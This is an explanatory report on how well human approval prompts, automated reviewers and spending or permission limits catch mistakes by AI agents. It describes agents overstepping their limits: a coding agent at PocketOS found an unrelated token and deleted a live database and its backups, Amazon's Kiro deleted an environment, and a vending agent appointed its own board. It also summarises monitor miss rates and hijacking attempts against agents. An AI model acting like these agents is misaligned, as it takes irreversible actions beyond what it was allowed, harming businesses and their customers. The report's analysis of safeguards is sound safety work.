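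The usual insurance for US brokerage accounts doesn't cover these losses. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces up to $500,000 of a customer's missing assets if a broker fails, including up to $250,000 in cash. If the broker is solvent and an agent buys the wrong stock, no assets are missing.

In June 2026, the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent makes the decision, and whether a broker's duties still apply when another company's AI places the trade. The SEC had not publicly replied when Finder wrote its comparison. Meanwhile, customers who want to approve trades themselves can use a service such as Coinbase Advisor, a separate Coinbase product that requires approval before it takes any action.

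## Approval prompts in coding agents: what reviewers catch

Coding agents provide the best available evidence on how well human approval works. A programmer using one can face hundreds of approval prompts a day, while someone whose agent shops or trades may only have to approve a few actions a week. The companies behind coding agents can also count how often people say yes. Programmers should be better at reviewing actions than most people, since they can read the commands they are approving.

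A bad command can do severe damage. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company, in nine seconds.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion of the company's production data to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later.

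Crane's company, PocketOS, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes before customers see them. It ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It searched for the access token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains. Crane says he didn't know it could also delete stored data.

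The agent sent Railway a single request that deleted the live database and its most recent backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had a record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

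When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands the user hadn't requested. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because agents can make things up, as the vending agent did with its purchasing script. However, Crane says the rules match Cursor's documentation and PocketOS's own settings, so the agent probably had received them, but they were only instructions in a prompt and nothing enforced them.

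Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was supposed to ask before running commands. His complaint about a missing confirmation step concerns Railway, which carried out the request without a further check. It is therefore unclear whether anyone at PocketOS clicked "approve" on the deletion.

### What Railway changed, and what PocketOS got back

A Railway spokesperson blamed a "rogue customer AI", according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. She said much of the delay in helping Crane happened because a support engineer thought someone was already working on his ticket. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, described agents with control of everything as "the new reality".

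Railway's guardrail, a 48-hour wait before erasing a deleted volume, applied only when a person deleted the volume through the company's website. When software sent the same request, Railway erased the volume immediately. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway as saying that the wait now applies to both.

Railway's chief executive restored the data on Sunday evening, within an hour, from separate disaster backups, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. The same article says that a three-month gap remained, which seems inconsistent with Tom's Hardware's report that PocketOS got its data back. Crane had described a three-month gap before the recovery, and The Deep Dive may have repeated that description. If so, the main harm was a weekend of disruption, and PocketOS was lucky that Railway had backups Crane didn't know about.

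Crane wants services like Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would probably have prevented this deletion. But a token that could only change domains would have prevented it without interrupting anyone, and the 48-hour wait would have let Crane reverse it, since he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

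### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in an engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, it put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Even careful reviewers would approve nearly every request, because most of the requests were probably harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. The high approval rate does suggest that many people click without reading, as Anthropic interprets it, but it is weak evidence. The 3% of requests that users rejected might not include the dangerous ones, since people also reject harmless commands they don't want.

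Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. They probably do, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design.

People's settings are evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

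### What changes with experience

Claude Code users gradually let the agent run without manual approval more often as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users.

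Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also tended to step back as they became more confident in the agent. One said that following the agent too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. Another had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

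More interruptions don't necessarily mean that people are preventing more damage, since none of the common reasons for interrupting in Anthropic's data was clearly to stop a dangerous command. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task.

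Some mistakes also happen too fast for a programmer to interrupt. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, and someone who looked away for about nine seconds could have missed the whole PocketOS deletion.

The most encouraging figure in the February study is that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, based on almost a million actions by many companies' agents, not only Claude Code. If that figure is right, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would mean reviewing one action in 125. An agent that takes 500 actions a day would need four approvals, and most people could read four requests properly.

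The real figure might be quite different, because a Claude model classified the actions with limited information about each agent, and some of the actions were probably tests. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo. An agent that mainly emails customers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

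Measuring what reviewers catch requires showing them requests that are known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, run through a research company and described in its August post. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

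The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes approval fatigue and automation bias, either of which could help explain the testers' result. Fatigue builds up over a session, whereas automation bias, or trusting the agent too readily, can affect even the first approval.

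The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue might not explain all of it. Even early in the session, before they'd had much time to tire, the testers missed about 83%. Fewer prompts would help, but probably not enough to make people good at catching dangerous commands.

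A programmer working on a live database would probably catch more than 13.6%, but would be unlikely to catch 89%. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the study while making auto mode the default, and people get more done when the agent doesn't keep stopping.

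Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected. A reviewer who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands would be doing little better than guessing if they also stopped 13% of harmless ones.

More careful reviewers can still miss a mistake if they check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents writing code, some of it with defects that caused no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed such a defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects much more often on some than on others.

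A good approval prompt therefore has to show what the action will do. Railway identified PocketOS's volume by a string of letters and numbers, and a person who saw only that string would have had little reason to object. A reviewer is much less likely to approve "This will delete the live database and all its backups" by accident. That warning should come from the service's own records, like the price in a shopping agent's approval request, because the agent in this case would have written that it was deleting a staging volume.

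Supervision works in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents that operate websites on a user's behalf, on pages with manipulative designs such as hidden terms or preselected options. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these tricks when supervising an agent. They avoided them by being cautious, often ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This is a sensible way to avoid a bad purchase, but fewer tasks get finished.

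Eight of the same participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. They also focused on whatever the agent was doing and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### Asking about fewer actions

The simplest way to reduce approval fatigue is to stop asking about actions that can't do much harm. In auto mode, Claude Code reads and searches files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder, since the programmer can check and undo the changes later.

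This only works if the software judges the risk correctly. An agent that is wrong about which system it is using will also be wrong about whether it needs permission. Railway could judge the risk better because it knew what the volume contained and that the request would delete its backups. It is therefore safer for the service that holds the data to decide, or at least help decide, which requests need approval.

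Another option is to have the user approve a plan once, before the agent starts. Users seem to read plans more carefully, and a plan explains what a series of commands is for. But a sensible plan for PocketOS's staging task would not have included deleting the live database, which the agent decided to do only after something went wrong.

Plan approval needs software that stops the agent when it does something the plan didn't cover. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of the Cursor team acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced those limits, after an agent had deleted files despite an instruction to stop. Owners should test these limits as they would any other approval gate.

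### Making mistakes possible to undo

A company can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't reach anything important. If the agent deletes a database there, the company can replace the sandbox. This setup lets a reviewer check the finished work instead of every command.

The agent in PocketOS's staging environment could read a file containing a token that worked on the live system, so the two were separate only as long as the agent didn't use the token. A proper sandbox would contain no credentials for anything outside it and would block connections to services the task didn't require.

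Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but a lot of work to maintain. Someone has to configure each new tool, and a task that needs the internet can't run in complete isolation. Sandboxes also don't help when somebody installs an agent's update on the live system, which is when it first affects customers.

Installing an update is a good point for human approval. An agent might run several hundred commands to write the one update a programmer installs each day, so the programmer has only one decision to make and can review all the finished work. Backups in another company's data centre and delayed deletion would make it possible to undo some of the mistakes he misses.

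### How an automated reviewer works

Automated reviewers are the main alternative for actions outside a sandbox. Claude Code uses another AI model as its reviewer. Anthropic's engineering post describes a two-stage version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the second stage reasons about the action at more length and makes the final decision.

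The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. This addresses part of what went wrong when an AI "CEO" reviewed the vending agent's discounts. Withholding the explanations may not help if the agent and the reviewer misunderstand the same instruction.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended, it stops instead.

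Anthropic's examples of what the reviewer should block include an agent that hit a login error and began searching for other tokens. Something similar happened at PocketOS, where the reviewer would have had another chance to block the agent when it tried to delete the volume.

### How often the automated reviewer is wrong

Anthropic has published several miss rates, which is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer let through:

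| What the reviewer had to catch | Number of cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Made-up attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Made-up attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements | not stated | 7% |

The first row is the most relevant to runaway actions because it covers real cases of an agent doing more than the user wanted. It is also the least precise, since the reviewer missed about nine of 52 actions and the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample may also make the reviewer look better than it is, because Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, which leaves out any mistake that nobody noticed.

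In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests.

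Anthropic ran the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, but it missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, compared with 17% for both stages together. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. A company whose agents work on live customer data might reasonably accept more interruptions to miss fewer overeager actions.

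At these rates, if ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the automated reviewer would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. A person who did as well as Anthropic's testers would have to answer 10,000 prompts and would stop one or two of the dangerous actions.

The study of testers suggests that having a person check whatever the automated reviewer allows would add very little. The automated reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers had stopped only six of those (5%), so adding the testers would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers had stopped about 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer caught, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

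Data from real use also favours the automated reviewer, although less clearly. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose which mode to use and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make it look worse than it is. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm.

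Some of Anthropic's other evidence is of little use for judging auto mode. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack Claude agents through malicious web pages and files, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without a reviewer, so the models were resisting nearly all attacks on their own.

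Cursor also has an automated reviewer, which blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. About 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These figures don't show how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses. Cursor found that the reviewer sometimes gave different answers about the same action, and adjusted it to be more consistent.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such a review differs from the study in which people caught 13.6%, because those testers were clicking through prompts in the middle of another job. An engineer who sits down to check one change to a live database knows that it matters and has time to look up what the command will do.

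### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

Amazon had a similar problem with its own coding agent, Kiro, but disputes press reports about the cause. In early 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had let Kiro change a system that customers used. According to The Standard's summary, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption in mid-December lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that AWS's AI tools had the same broad permissions as a human operator, and that AWS didn't yet require a second person to review their changes. The *Financial Times* reported a second outage involving an AI tool.

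Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, but argues that the engineer's login had more permissions than it should have, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. That is true, and narrower permissions would have been the best fix. But an engineer with the same login might not have chosen to delete the whole environment, as Kiro did.

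An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default. So either the engineer approved the deletion without catching the mistake, or someone had changed the default and nobody had the chance to catch it. Amazon hasn't said which happened.

After the outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems). The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't explain who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents. If the peer only approves the engineer's login, an agent using that login could still delete something an hour later. It would be better for the peer to review the change itself, as a second technician could have done at Knight Capital.

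Amazon's shopping business had its own outages a few weeks later. Fortune (2026) cited an internal email, first reported by the *Financial Times*, in which a senior vice president discussed having senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Canadian Occupational Safety (*Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*) that it was inaccurate to suggest that every such change now needed a senior engineer's approval. A rule covering every change would probably have caused approval fatigue among senior engineers, so a narrower one makes more sense.

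### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

In the EU, human oversight will soon be a legal requirement for some AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, tells providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
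- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it. It doesn't require a person to approve every action. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

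The high-risk category covers AI systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as safety components in regulated products such as machinery. Most coding and shopping agents fall outside it, so Article 14 wouldn't have applied to PocketOS. It might apply to an AI shop manager, because the category includes systems that decide whether to dismiss employees. Luna recommended a dismissal in San Francisco, and if Mona did the same in Stockholm, the café would probably need to meet these requirements.

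The obligations were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect that July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority is important because people can see a problem and still not know when they should step in, as happened when Knight Capital's staff didn't know when to disconnect the router. Awareness of automation bias is probably less useful, since someone can know about it and still approve the fifty-first prompt without reading it.

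Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes that a human overseer must catch. A company could occasionally insert fake dangerous requests, as Anthropic's researchers did, and count how many its reviewers stop. If they stop only one in seven, the company shouldn't rely on them as its main safeguard.

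## Which limit or approval would have stopped which failure

A company's main safeguard can be simple. For most of the failures from Knight Capital to PocketOS, a single limit in ordinary software would probably have been enough.

The last two columns of the table are inferences from the published facts. Nobody has rerun these failures with the missing control in place.

| Case | Kind of failure | Time to harm | Could anyone undo it? | Control missing or failed | Simplest control that would probably have stopped it |
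|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Repeated trades | Past its $2 million limit in about a second | Mostly not | Position limit that no software enforced | Firm-wide cap that blocks new orders |
| Quoine | Wrong price | Six days after the fault began | Yes, but doing so broke a contract | Check that the account could pay | Refuse purchases the account can't cover |
| Moonwell | Wrong price | Probably minutes | No | Check on sudden price changes | Block a new price that differs from the old one by more than half |
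| Taco Bell's 18,000 waters | Oversized order | No known harm | Nothing to undo | Apparently none, as an employee took over | Quantity limit in the ordering software |
| One-dollar Tahoe | Wrong price | No known loss | Nothing to undo | Instructions in the prompt | Leave the sale to employees, as the dealer did |
| Air Canada | Wrong information | When the customer bought his tickets | Only through compensation | Nothing tied the answer to the published policy | Show the policy word for word |
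| Vending agent's Happy Hour | Wrong price | Not published | Yes, the agent cancelled orders | Price floor | Price floor based on recorded costs |
| Café's ten orders to one supplier | Repeated orders | Two days | Not the delivery fees | Record of open orders | One combined order a day |
| Café's 120 eggs | Wrong product | Within a week | Probably not | Check by someone who knew the kitchen | A barista reads the weekly order |
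| Lobstar Wilde | Oversized transfer | Seconds | Only if the recipient agreed | Limit on transfers | $500 cap per transfer |
| DN42 scan | Repeated charges | About a day | Partly, as AWS reduced the bill | Limit on servers | Quota on the number and size of servers |
| Operator's eggs | Unapproved purchase | Under ten minutes | Unclear | Confirmation step | Approval gate that software enforces |
| PocketOS | Unwanted deletion | Nine seconds | Mostly, from backups the founder didn't know about | Token with too much access | Token that can only change web domains |

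In ten of the 13 rows, the simplest control is software, and in the other three, a person. This count overstates how well software limits work, because each one fits a failure that has already happened. An owner choosing limits in advance would need several and could still forget one. Lobstar Wilde's developer, writing as pashpashpash, admits that he knew to check a balance before and after a transaction but still made an oversight.

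### How the failures differ

People can stop a failure in progress only if it is slow enough. PocketOS's agent finished its deletion in nine seconds, so only a control already in place could have prevented it. People had a day or more to stop the DN42 and café agents, so a message after the third similar server or order would have been enough if someone had read it.

Customers tricked the car dealer's chatbot and the vending agents, while Knight's router, the café agent and Lobstar Wilde failed without anyone tricking them. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), Project Vend's agents lost more than $1,000 in offices and newsrooms. Manipulation makes it harder to choose a limit, because someone who learns that orders under $100 go through unchecked can keep asking for $99 orders, whereas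 an honest mistake is unlikely to fall just below the limit.

An attacker can also use an agent without talking to it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote, gives a hypothetical example. A company lets a procurement agent use its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent relies on, and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the payments come from a trusted agent. A cap on payments would limit the loss here too.

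The incidents with the most striking numbers often lost the business the least money. The 18,000 waters, the one-dollar Tahoe and the Happy Hour's $493,345 never reached payment or delivery, while Air Canada had to pay C$650.88. In the first three cases, a person still had to act before the business lost much. An owner who relied on the headlines to decide where to add approval steps would add them where people already had the final say.

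Other people may also bear the loss. The SEC found that Knight's mistaken trades gave some other traders worse prices and others better ones. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a smaller case, first reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant reserved gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and couldn't undo this. The user had no financial reason to pay for a check that would have protected the other customer.

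### When a review is worth its cost

An approval gate is worth having if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. For a single action, that means:

p × L × d > cost of review and delay

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the unrecoverable loss, and d is the share of errors the reviewer catches.

Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day. Of these, 950 are small, 1% of them are wrong, and each error costs the company $10. The other 50 are large, 2% of them are wrong, and each error costs $500. A review costs $0.50, a minute's pay for a reviewer who earns $30 an hour. The reviewer catches 80% of errors.

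With no review, the company loses an average of $95 a day on the small actions and $500 on the large ones. Reviewing everything costs $500 and saves $476, so the company would be slightly better off with no review. Reviewing only the large actions costs $25 and saves $400. Reviewing the small actions costs $475 and could save only $95, even with a perfect reviewer.

Fatigue makes reviewing everything even less worthwhile. If reading 1,000 requests a day halves the share of errors the reviewer catches, reviewing everything saves only $238. Adding the small actions to the reviewer's work would then cost the company $475 more and save it $162 less. An owner therefore can't judge each approval requirement separately, because every extra request may make the reviewer worse at catching errors in the others.

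Owners will rarely know these numbers well, but rough estimates may be good enough. Reviewing one large action saves $8 on average and costs 50 cents, so review would still be worthwhile if the true saving were a tenth of that estimate. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, reviewing the large actions would still save $68 a day and cost $25.

If waiting for approval also cost the company $10 per large order, perhaps because some suppliers sold out, the approval gate would cost $525 a day and save only $400. The company would have to approve orders faster or review fewer of them for the gate to be worthwhile.

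If a supplier takes back a mistaken $500 order of napkins for a $20 fee, L is only $20. At the same 2% error rate, a review would save 32 cents on average and cost 50 cents, so it would be cheaper to buy from suppliers who accept returns than to check every order.

### Where to set the threshold

Published guidance mostly describes which kinds of action need approval and leaves owners to choose the amounts. IMDA's example is a payment "above a predefined amount". IMDA also acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale.

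CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's summary of IMDA's framework, recommends more human involvement in more complex tasks. But complexity is a poor guide to the possible loss, since Lobstar Wilde's transfer and PocketOS's deletion were both simple requests.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies also want people to keep approving high-impact actions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also accepts "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which the agent runs by itself while people watch and step in when needed. That could work for the café's orders, but it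 would have been too slow to stop the failure at PocketOS.

An owner can get an actual figure by rearranging the rule:

smallest loss worth reviewing = cost of review and delay ÷ (p × d)

If a review costs 50 cents, 1% of actions are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, review saves more than it costs when an error would lose more than $62.50. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, that threshold rises to about $370. Reviewing actions where an error would lose $300 then costs more than it saves, so the company needs a hard limit or a better reviewer.

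The error rate should come from a random sample of the agent's actions, including ones nobody reviewed at the time. Checking 200 actions a month at 50 cents each would cost $100. An owner who counted only complaints would miss errors nobody noticed and would probably set the threshold too high.

### Cumulative caps

A threshold for single actions doesn't work if a large order arrives in pieces. If an agent places a mistaken $5,000 order as 100 orders of $50, each one falls below the $62.50 threshold. The agent might split the order because it buys each office's supplies separately, not to avoid review. A cumulative cap, which limits the total over a period, would catch these orders. US brokers' capital thresholds have to cover their total trading for the same reason.

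The rule also uses an average error rate, but software errors often come in clusters. On an ordinary day, nine or ten of the 950 small actions are wrong and cost about $95 in total. If the agent gets stuck in a loop, all 950 could be wrong and cost $9,500, and none would be large enough for review.

A daily cap on all small orders wouldn't help much. If each small order is $10, the agent's legitimate small orders total $9,500 a day, so the cap must be at least that high. Narrower caps, such as one for each supplier, work better. If the agent buys from 40 suppliers and spends about $240 a day with each, a daily cap of $400 per supplier would stop a loop at one supplier after 40 small orders, and would stop the split $5,000 order after eight pieces.

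InfoQ notes that cloud spending alerts for a single service can catch a problem sooner than alerts for the whole account. The agency that received the $14,000 bill had expected its chatbot to cost less than $100, using one of Anthropic's cheaper models. A $200 cap on that service would have prevented nearly all of the loss if AWS had enforced it immediately, but AWS's delayed billing data makes such a cap unreliable. The agency could instead have blocked the models it didn't need, which AWS had enabled by default.

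The cap should apply to the account that pays, because some agents can create other agents to do part of their work. Ten new agents with a $400 limit each could together spend $4,000.

When an agent reaches a cap, the software can hold further orders and ask a person what to do. This request is easier to judge than the individual orders, because few people would question one $10 order for paper cups but most would notice 40 in a day.

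The rule is harder to apply to rare disasters, because nobody can estimate p well for something that hasn't happened yet. After 1,000 actions without a disaster, an owner can be about 95% confident that the chance is below 0.3% per action. If a disaster would cost $100,000, a review that catches 80% of disasters could be worth anything from almost nothing to $240 per action. An average is also a poor guide when a single loss could close the business.

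The owner can set the cumulative cap on money at an amount the business could survive losing, without estimating p. A cumulative cap doesn't protect a database, because one deletion can do all the damage. The owner should remove the agent's ability to delete the database, delay the deletion, or require approval every time, even if the agent has never wrongly deleted one.

Harm to third parties is easy to leave out of the rule. L was zero for the gym user because the losses fell on other customers. Owners could count other people's losses as their own, but they have little reason to unless someone makes them pay. A cap on the number of actions is more practical, such as a limit on how many orders an agent cancels or how many strangers it emails. The cap on removing other customers from the gym's waiting list should have been zero, and the gym's booking system was the best place to enforce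 it.

### The case against approval gates

There is a good case against approval gates even where the calculation favours them. At a minute each, 1,000 reviews take nearly 17 hours, so a company would need at least two full-time reviewers, who might be able to place many of the orders themselves in that time. A gate can also delay the repair of a mistake, as Moonwell's vote and compulsory waiting period did.

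The most serious objection is that the reviewer may take the blame for errors she had little chance of preventing. A reviewer who reads all 1,000 requests and catches 80% of the errors still approves about two wrong actions a day, or ten in a working week. The records will show that she approved each one, so if one does serious damage, her employer can call it human error, even though the employer chose the agent, the workload and what appeared on her screen.

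The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely control. A similar problem arose when Rekt asked "who exactly signed off?" after Moonwell's loss, and when Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error".

This is a strong argument against making people approve every action, but a much weaker one against requiring approval at a few well-chosen points. Someone who reviews only the 50 large actions spends less than an hour a day doing so. If she catches 80% of the errors, she misses about one a week.

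Approval requirements don't have to slow down emergency measures, since a company can let any employee lower an agent's limits immediately and require approval only to raise them.

The company should also choose who approves an agent's actions, and keep the list of approvers where the agent can't change it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) mentions a vending agent that created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman.

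It's fair to hold a reviewer responsible only if she had enough time, could see what the action would do, and was free to refuse it. The manager who set the agent's limits should be responsible for losses within them. A manager who caps spending at $400 per supplier has accepted that the agent might waste $400 on each one. Holding managers responsible for those losses would give them a reason to set limits carefully instead of adding another approval step and blaming whoever clicked "approve".
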